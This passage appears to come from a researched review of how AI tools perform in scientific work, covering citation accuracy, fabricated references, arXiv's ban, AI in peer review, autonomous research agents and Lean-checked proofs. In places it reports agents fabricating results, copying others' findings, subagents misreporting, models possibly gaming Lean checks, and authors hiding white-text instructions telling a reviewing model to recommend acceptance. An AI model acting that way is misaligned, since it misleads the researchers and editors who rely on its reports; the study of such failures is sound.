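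The developers also asked 16 experts to compare the tool's answers with answers that other experts had written to 108 questions. The judges preferred the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human ones 70 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-4o alone only 32 per cent of the time. OpenScholar's answers were more than twice as long as the human ones, which could have swayed the judges, but when the developers shortened them for 50 of the questions, the judges still preferred them or called a tie in 75 per cent of comparisons, about the same as before. More importantly, the human writers spent only about an hour on each answer, so the result shows that the tool can compete with an hour of an expert's work, which is much less than goes into a published review. The judges also complained that the tool sometimes cited outdated or unrepresentative papers.

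### Missed papers

A missed paper is the hardest failure for a reader to notice, because nothing in the answer shows that it is missing. Measuring how many papers a tool misses requires a list of the papers it should have found.

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against the 3,815 papers cited in the classification schemes of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. The researchers gave each survey's topic to seven deep research agents, which run many web searches and then write a long report. The best of the seven, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of the papers the experts had cited. Gemini found 15 per cent and Perplexity 7 per cent. Three newer agents found at most 25 per cent, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, so a larger share of their lists was irrelevant.

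These figures probably understate the agents' performance. Two experts who surveyed the same topic wouldn't cite identical papers, so some of the "missed" papers may be optional and some of the "irrelevant" ones useful. But such differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 per cent. A scientist who relies on one agent's report to find out whether anyone has tried her idea could easily get the wrong answer.

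Missed papers matter even more in a systematic review, which is supposed to find every study on a narrow question and often informs medical treatment. Reviewers start with a broad search and then screen the results for relevance. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined 54 sets of screening decisions by language models and found that in 46 of them the model rejected more than half of the relevant studies. The share of relevant studies lost ranged from 14 to 100 per cent, and no model did well on every dataset. If a model wrongly keeps a paper, somebody wastes a few minutes reading it, but if it wrongly rejects one, the review may never include that evidence. A review team should set the tool to keep doubtful papers, as long as it still saves them work.

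After screening, the team copies details such as sample sizes from each paper into a table. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, counts an entry as correct if it matches the reference answer and includes at least one quotation that appears in the source paper. The system's entries passed this test 70 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 56 per cent for a single prompt to the same models. A person still has to check whether the quotation supports the entry, because the test doesn't cover that.

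Developers of these tools often think well of them while admitting that they aren't good enough yet. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) looked at 118 papers that gave an entirely positive overall verdict on using language models for systematic reviews. Of these, 52 per cent also reported that the method fell short of the standard such reviews require. Papers presenting software were the least informative, and almost a third of them reported no evaluation.

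### Organising what a tool has found

A good survey also shows how the papers relate to each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately. They gave the exact papers from each survey to 16 configurations of recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked for a hierarchy of topics. The experts' hierarchies averaged almost five levels, while the models' usually had about three. Models also tended to create narrow categories for single papers.

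On ten of the surveys, two graduate students did the same task without seeing the experts' version. One measure compares the chain of categories above each paper with the chain in the expert's scheme. The students averaged 54 per cent on this measure and the models 27 to 30 per cent. A list with no organisation scores about 27 per cent. Part of the gap between the students and the models comes from the models' shallower hierarchies, but the students were still 13 percentage points ahead of the strongest model after adjusting for depth. Al Kalbani and colleagues also found the tools weak at synthesis.

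### Invented papers and links

Retrieval greatly reduces the number of invented sources, but it doesn't eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the web links that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 gave in response to 100 research queries. They tried each link, and if it failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and since disappeared. If not, they classed the link as invented. (The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may have been real.)

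Each system invented between 3 and 13 per cent of its links. Deep research agents invented 10.7 per cent and models that ran a simple search invented 4.8 per cent, but the agents' figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of their links and invented 13.3 per cent of its own, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 per cent. The study suggests that it may cite only pages it has visited, though outsiders can't confirm this.

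This failure is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links and told them to correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16 per cent to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, and to below 1 per cent for the Claude and Gemini models. A much smaller model used the same program but often proposed bad links again after the program had flagged them. The status of about a fifth of the links from Claude and GPT-5.1 remained uncertain, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

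### Real papers that don't support the claim

A link checker can't detect when a cited paper exists but doesn't support the claim. Somebody has to open the source and compare it with the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a way to automate this comparison. Software splits an agent's report into claim-citation pairs, fetches every source and has evaluators score each pair. Such evaluators can also make mistakes, particularly when the claim depends on a technical detail.

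*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that the accuracy of deep research agents' citations ranges from 40 to 80 per cent across systems. One of its examples is ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers whose titles looked relevant but which had used different catalysts or starting materials.

The microbiologist can guard against missed papers by searching with several tools and following the reference lists of key papers. Software can catch most invented papers. But she herself still has to read the relevant pages of the papers her argument depends on.

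### Editing, translating and drafting

When a model edits a paragraph, the author can compare the old and new versions line by line. The main danger is a subtle change in meaning. For example, changing "the pump may contribute to tolerance" to "the pump confers tolerance" makes the sentence smoother but the claim much stronger.

Translation is harder to check because the author needs to read both languages well, and those who most need a translation often can't. They could ask a bilingual colleague to read at least the abstract and conclusions, or have another model translate the text back and compare the result with the original.

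Authors have more to check when a model drafts text, because it supplies some of the claims as well as the words. If the microbiologist's notes don't mention the temperature at which she grew her cultures, a model drafting the methods section may fill in 37 °C because that is the usual figure. She would have to check every number against her laboratory records. *AI-Assisted Tools for Scientific Review Writing* notes that researchers have used models to write abstracts and introductions, and some have listed a model as a co-author. Introductions are particularly risky to delegate because they consist largely of claims about other people's papers.

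Grant applications raise a further problem because applicants use them to promise future work. A model can write a persuasive plan for 18 months of experiments without any information about whether the laboratory has the staff or equipment to do them. Applications also contain unpublished ideas, so applicants should check what the AI company may do with the text before pasting it in.

Few authors follow journals' disclosure rules, and the disclosures are of limited use to readers even when they do. A statement such as "We used ChatGPT to improve the language" doesn't show which sentences changed or whether anyone checked them. The alternative is to hold authors responsible for the text however they produced it. arXiv, the largest preprint server, has moved in this direction because fabricated citations have spread.

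### Fabricated citations in the literature

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The researchers looked up each reference's title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they couldn't find.

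Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the failure rate before language models became common and attributed the later increase to invented references. If 1.5 per cent of references failed before ChatGPT and 1.9 per cent fail now, they would estimate that 0.4 per cent of references are now invented. This method avoids judging each reference individually, but it assumes that nothing else made references harder to find.

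By August 2025, an estimated 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv were invented, compared with 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Rates were higher in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing, which suggests that language models were a major cause.

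Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. This suggests that the problem typically comes from authors who accepted some of a model's suggestions without looking them up, and that entirely made-up papers account for little of it. Authors with few earlier publications and those in small teams were more likely to cite non-existent work. Real scientists named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 69 per cent more publications than those named in comparable real references.

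Studies of individual fields also found sharp increases:

- In biomedicine, the *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports. One paper in 2,828 had such a citation in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026.
- In language technology, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them were from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025.
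- In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At the field's largest conference in the sample, SIGCSE TS, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one untraceable reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even 2 points is one paper in 50, far more than the one in 277 that Topaz and colleagues found. The methods probably explain part of the difference, since Topaz and colleagues counted the fabrications they identified, while Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from an increase. The true share could be higher than either estimate. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* had a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, and a search by title alone would have passed it as genuine.

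Editors and moderators catch only some of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got through moderation. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85 per cent of the non-existent references remained after peer review.

### arXiv's ban and submission limit

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated content that they clearly haven't checked. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that the rule requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as fabricated references or instructions to a chatbot left in the manuscript. Maruccia gives the example of a stray "would you like to make any changes?" A moderator must flag the evidence and a section chair must confirm it. A single offence is enough for a ban, though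 the author can appeal. After the ban ends, the author can post a paper on arXiv only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted it.

arXiv still allows authors to use AI. Its code of conduct makes every author responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it, so a scientist who never touched the reference list could presumably be banned for a co-author's carelessness. The rule also explains why it makes little sense to list a model as an author, since a model can't take responsibility for anything.

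The ban gives authors a strong reason to look up their references, which takes only a few minutes. It will probably do less about citations of real papers that don't support the claim, because those errors are rarely incontrovertible. It does little against competent fraud. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions a researcher who created a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment he had never performed.

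In October arXiv went further and limited authors to two submissions a month, according to Gooding (2026). Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators couldn't keep up. The limit has been controversial because it applies to everyone, and *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes a sharper debate about how to protect the literature. The limit should reduce the moderators' workload, but it isn't well suited to stopping fabricated citations, because these are spread thinly over many papers and most of the researchers responsible could keep posting at their usual rate.

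### Peer review

About a quarter of scientists use AI to assess manuscripts, though some of them may only check their own. Many journals restrict or forbid the use of AI in peer review.

The first argument for allowing models in peer review is the workload. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, received 11,603 submissions in 2025, and each needed several reviews. A model can read a paper in minutes and apply the same checklist to every one. It could also do checks that reviewers skip. If 85 per cent of invented references in preprints remain in the journal version, few reviewers can be looking them up, and software could do so for every submission.

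One objection to using chatbots in peer review is confidentiality. Authors send a journal their unpublished work on the understanding that only editors and reviewers will see it, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot gives it to an outside company. A journal could avoid this by running a model under its own contract, but it would then have to tell authors.

Manipulation is harder to prevent. An author can hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling any model that reads the file to recommend acceptance. A person wouldn't see it, but the model receives it with the rest of the paper. Even if journals strip out hidden text, authors could test drafts on the same model the journal uses until they found the wording it scored highest.

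The most serious objection is that a model's judgement may be shallow. To decide whether a result is new, a reviewer needs to know what others have already done, and agents that find only a quarter of the papers experts cite can't reliably find that out. A model can still write a confident paragraph about novelty, and an overworked editor may not notice that little evidence supports it.

ICLR avoided some of these problems by having AI comment on the reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the experiment, which aimed to reduce the number of reviews with little useful information. An agent checked selected reviews for three common types of problem and posted suggestions about an hour after each review was submitted. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the suggestions. The reviewer, who knew they came from a language model, could ignore them, and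 the agent couldn't change the review.

The agent gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, which the organisers chose at random to measure the feedback's effect. This experiment is better suited to showing whether feedback makes reviews more informative than whether it leads the conference to accept better papers, since a detailed review can still be wrong.

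## How much of an analysis or a whole project can an agent carry out?

An agent can take a dataset and a question and return a finished analysis. In machine learning, where the experiments run on a computer, it can carry a project from the first idea to a formatted paper. The code usually works, but the agent is much less dependable at making choices, such as how to measure something or when to give up on an idea.

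### One dataset and one question

Suppose the microbiologist has grown the altered and the normal bacteria at several copper concentrations. She gives a coding agent the spreadsheet and asks whether deleting the pump gene slows growth. The agent writes a short plan, opens the file and lists its columns. Its next program stops with an error because some entries are "n/a" instead of numbers. The agent rewrites the line that failed and runs the program again. It then fits a curve to each culture's data, compares the two groups, draws a chart and writes up the result.

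This loop works well for mistakes that produce an error message, but many questionable choices don't produce one. If the curve-fitting fails for four cultures, the agent may drop them. Copper may have stopped growth altogether in those cultures, so dropping them could hide the effect she is looking for. The agent also has to choose a measure of growth, such as the fastest rate or the final density, and decide whether cultures on the same plate count as independent. She didn't mention any of these choices in her question, and the agent may leave them out of its report.

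Human analysts face the same choices and make them differently from one another. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

### Agents that disagree

Agents disagree in much the same way. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same trading records for a large American stock fund, about seven billion rows from 2015 to 2024, and asked them the same six questions about how the market had changed. They kept the agents apart because in trial runs some had found and copied the others' results.

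One of the widest disagreements was about trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 per cent. Both can be true because the fund's price rose a great deal over the decade, so fewer shares could trade for more money. The choice of measure accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between the agents' answers. On another question, the typical answer was positive or negative depending on whether the agent ignored the plus and minus signs in an intermediate calculation.

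The choice of measure also varied by model. To measure how efficient the market was, 87 per cent of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 used one family of measures, and every agent running Opus 4.6 used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 of them counted shares, so their answers on volume were far closer together. A scientist who gets the same answer from five runs of Codex has therefore learned something about how the model tends to work, but not whether a different measure would give the same answer.

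After the agents reviewed each other's work in writing, 42 per cent of them changed a measure, but their answers were as spread out as before. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Many answers moved closer together, mainly because the agents copied what they saw. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87 per cent switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

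Part of this disagreement comes from vague questions, since "volume" can mean two things. Bertran and colleagues avoided this by telling their agents exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four models from 2025. On a question about television news and political opinions, the estimated effects still ranged from negative to positive among analyses that passed an audit, depending on choices such as how many other variables to adjust for and whether to combine survey years.

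The auditor, another language model, read the full record of each analysis and rejected about a third of them. Under neutral instructions, it rejected 5 per cent of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29 per cent of those by Qwen3 Coder. In pilot runs, some agents had reported entirely made-up results, and others had repeated the published findings of the referee study without analysing the data.

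### Steering an agent towards an answer

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But when the instructions openly encouraged a search for supporting results, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when the instructions called it implausible. The audit reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

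A stated belief had a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026). They told each of 160 agents to analyse the data rigorously, but gave them opposite beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Every agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report.

The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the later rounds, and the final choice widened the gap further. For example, two agents obtained almost the same negative estimate for immigration. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence, while the agent with the opposite belief attributed it to differences between countries and added further adjustments. The two sides still reported opposing results when the researchers scrambled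 the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes.

The long search probably explains why belief mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues. An agent that must try 100 models has many more chances to favour one side than an agent that only has to deliver a single analysis.

The problem was hard to spot from the reports. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160. Human experts checked a sample of 40, and for 78 per cent of these, most of the experts assigned to the report found no major error. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher who wants a particular answer can easily keep running analyses until one gives it. A researcher who only mentions what she expects may introduce some of the same bias by accident. The microbiologist should ask her question neutrally and keep a record of every analysis the agent tried.

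Miao and colleagues propose using agents to measure the problem as well. Their "m-value" is the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They applied it to an earlier study in which human teams analysed the immigration data, and 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5 per cent. The measure is only as good as the agents' range of analyses, though, and that range can be too narrow. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58 per cent of the human teams in the study they imitated had used a method based on relative changes. (The instructions may have encouraged the trend.)

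### Searching for better programs

Trying hundreds of variants and keeping the best is dangerous when the analyst wants a particular conclusion, but it works very well when there is a trustworthy score. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which is built around such a score.

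In ERA, a scientist supplies a task and a measure of quality, such as how accurately a program forecasts hospital admissions in weeks it hasn't seen. A language model writes a program and then altered versions of it, and the software runs and scores each one. The attempts form a tree, with each new program branching off an earlier one. The search mostly extends high-scoring branches but sometimes returns to neglected ones, because one change may turn a mediocre program into an excellent one. ERA did best when it also drew on research ideas from outside sources.

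The first version of the preprint reported that 40 new methods for analysing data from single cells beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also reported that 14 models forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Other tasks included predicting the activity of neurons in zebrafish and calculating difficult integrals.

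AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind, uses a method based on evolution. It keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to alter the promising ones, and adds the best results to the collection. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Google DeepMind also tested it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

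A multiplication method can be checked, but a forecasting program is harder to score because it can do well on the test data by luck. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, but chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will typically be more than three points too high. Researchers can correct for this by testing the top-scoring program once on data not used in the search.

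A score can also reward the wrong thing. If the microbiologist told such a system to find the analysis with the most statistically significant difference between her bacteria, it would find one whether or not the pump mattered. At the usual threshold, about five in every 100 independent tests of a non-existent effect come out significant. She could safely use the search to find the program that best predicts growth at copper concentrations it wasn't fitted to, but accurate predictions wouldn't show whether the pump is the cause.

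### The AI Scientist

Whole research projects rarely have a score as clear as a forecasting error. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, instead uses language models to make many of the judgements. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes how it works.

Given a broad topic in machine learning, the system proposes ideas and plans for testing them, searches the literature, and discards ideas too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the experiments. In the more open-ended version, the experiments form a tree, as in ERA, and when a program crashes the system can try to repair it or extend a different branch. The experiments pass through four stages: a basic working version, tuning, the main tests, and ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes. At the end of each stage,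 a language model picks the most promising experiment to build on. The system then fills in a conference template from its notes, searches for papers to cite, and gives the manuscript to an automated reviewer.

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' permission. The human reviewers knew that some of the submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two did not meet the threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned.

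This showed that a system could produce, without human edits, a paper that reviewers at a real workshop found acceptable. But the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. Three ordinary submissions would have had a 97 per cent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), so one success in three is not a strong result. The team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

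The test also provides little evidence of how often the system produces acceptable work, because people chose the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues reply that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to pick them out. According to the contribution statements in the 2025 preprint *The AI Scientist-v2* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues, team members read many generated papers to select the submissions. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop and whether the code matched the paper's description of it. An unsupervised system would have to make these judgements itself.

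Lu and colleagues also report that newer models write better papers, but they judge quality by the automated reviewer's scores. On papers from 2025, the reviewer's decisions were about as accurate as those of human reviewers by one overall measure. But a high score from it is weak evidence that a paper is good, because it accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers in an earlier experiment.

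In March 2025, the start-up Autoscience said that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its agent Carl. It said people had approved some of the research steps and helped with citations and formatting. As with the AI Scientist, acceptance at a workshop doesn't confirm that the findings are correct.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, works on data that scientists have already collected, in fields from neuroscience to materials science. According to Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues in *Kosmos* (2025), a scientist supplies a dataset and a broad aim, and the system runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it gives up to ten tasks to agents that analyse data or read papers. It stores summaries of their findings in a shared record, which it uses to set the next tasks. In an average run, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports links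 to an analysis or a publication.

To check Kosmos's accuracy, its developers asked experts to verify 102 statements from three reports without seeing the original code or citations. The experts found 79.4 per cent of them accurate. The figure was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent for those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for those that combined the two into an interpretation. A typical Kosmos discovery contains 25 claims, so at the overall rate about five would be wrong, and these would often be the interpretations that readers care about most.

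In one of its developers' own examples, Kosmos analyzed the data soundly but drew too strong a conclusion. The developers gave it unpublished data on the brains of mice whose body temperature had fallen. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals almost exactly matched the original researchers' figures, and it too concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But it also ruled out the brain making new ones. The data couldn't settle that, because they recorded the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it.

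Mitchener and colleagues report that scientists thought a full run was equivalent to about six months of their own work. A separate calculation, which allowed 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, gave 4.1 months. That calculation assumes all 1,500 papers were worth reading, but an expert might have picked out the 50 that mattered. The scientists' estimate doesn't have that flaw, but it is a guess by seven groups that were working with the company.

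*When AI Does Science* (2025) is an outside test of Kosmos on three problems in radiation biology. One result held up, one was uncertain and one was false. Three results are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason to check each finding separately. Kosmos has changed since these tests. According to Edison Scientific, the older version passed each task to an agent with specialized tools, while the newer agents write the code they need.

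### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that peer review is a poor way to measure what agents can do. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the leading AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

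Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could grade the results. The first question was whether developers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by altering its weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate because the data have changed.

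Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model, further credit for computing, and full access to the web. It could also request reviews of its drafts from other AI systems. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the surrounding software, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable paper. The authors rejected both papers:

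| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents handled the practical work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers more appealing, unlike the two research agents Shah tested. Subagents, to which the main agents delegated tasks, misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case.

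The logs showed five recurring failures. One was poor judgement about what a publishable paper needs. The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and drew broad conclusions from them. The TabPFN agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals. When these failed, it claimed that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

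They also responded to setbacks without much creativity. Their first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches, but when a test failed, they narrowed their claims and added caveats where a researcher might have designed a better test. A related problem was that they failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then never changed course in the remaining 110 hours before the original deadline.

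Both agents managed their resources badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents spent less than half of their language model budgets. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given.

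A different model might have avoided these problems, so the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a dataset with real changes, which was a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and its paper added nothing new. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

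### What two cases can establish

Two failures are too few to show how often agents fail. Before the experiment, the median prediction among the 12 collaborators surveyed was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, two such projects would both fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the scores alone are little evidence against the prediction.

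The logs are more informative than the scores because they show how the agents failed. The same problems appeared in both projects and in two earlier pilot runs, and most of them also appeared in the run with the other model, so a single badly chosen question is unlikely to have caused them. The team also doubts that more time would have helped, since the agents didn't use all the time they had.

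The results still call for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs. Their collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just stuck to an early conclusion. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited, and plans further tests with newer models. The study is good evidence of specific weaknesses in the agents of mid-2026, but it doesn't show that those weaknesses are permanent.

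### Execution and judgement

Agents are most reliable when someone has already specified the result. Kirgis and colleagues note that a similar agent had built and released an iPhone app on its own, and that agents have become much better at reproducing published research from its data and code. Gao and Xiao's agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten published studies they tried. The whole assessment cost a median of $56 per study.

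The same assessment also showed that agents can check each other's work. One agent listed the alternative analyses for each study, another ruled out the invalid ones, a third wrote the code and a fourth reviewed it. Before the human check, the reviewer found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. One was an invalid procedure, labelled in the code as a randomisation test, that would have produced plausible numbers.

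Running the alternative analyses was easier than judging what they meant. In most of the ten studies, the direction of the main result held in nearly all the valid analyses, but its statistical significance often did not. In one study, the result kept its direction in 95 per cent of the valid analyses but stayed significant in only 3 per cent. How a reader judges that study depends on which analyses are reasonable, and an agent had made that selection too. Gao and Xiao leave the final judgement to researchers.

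Models can recognise bad research to some extent. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as equally important. If such reviews were reliable, developers could use them as a score to train agents to do better research. So far there is little evidence that they are reliable. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well.

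## What have models contributed to new findings in mathematics and the laboratory?

In 2026, language models settled several open mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. In biology they have proposed explanations and drug candidates that did well in laboratory tests, but people ran the tests, and some of the ideas were close to published work.

Claims are much easier to confirm in mathematics than in the laboratory. A written proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to check that each line follows from the earlier ones, and if they all do, the theorem is true. However good the argument for the copper pump is, the microbiologist still needs weeks at the bench to test it, and even a clear result may leave other explanations open.

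### How Lean checks a proof

Reading a long proof is slow, and tired readers miss errors. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Formalisation is the translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language.

A model might cheat to pass the check, for example by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how a program called Comparator prevents this. Comparator holds a trusted copy of the theorem and accepts a submission only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes when Lean's kernel rechecks it from scratch.

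Formalisation can take far more work than the proof itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines to formalise in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

A proof that Lean accepts can still mislead, for example when the formal statement differs from what mathematicians meant. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) notes that Formal Conjectures, a public library of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections for such mismatches. The dataset's creators formalised 50 theorems by hand and reviewed them, and AI models still found mistakes in 11. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial,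 without which the theorem was false.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is based on. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so its validity did not confirm the original argument.

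The same team found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code for a much more important result. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore be fairly confident of the theorem, but they still have to check the written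 proof before learning from it.

### An Erdős problem from 1931

Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website. The first, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is 7 instead of 8.

Erdős asked how small the largest number, *N*, can be in a set of *n* positive integers whose subsets all have different sums. Powers of two give *N* = 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and later mathematicians got *N* down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős and Leo Moser proved that *N* must be at least some constant times 2ⁿ/√*n*. Erdős conjectured that *N* must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

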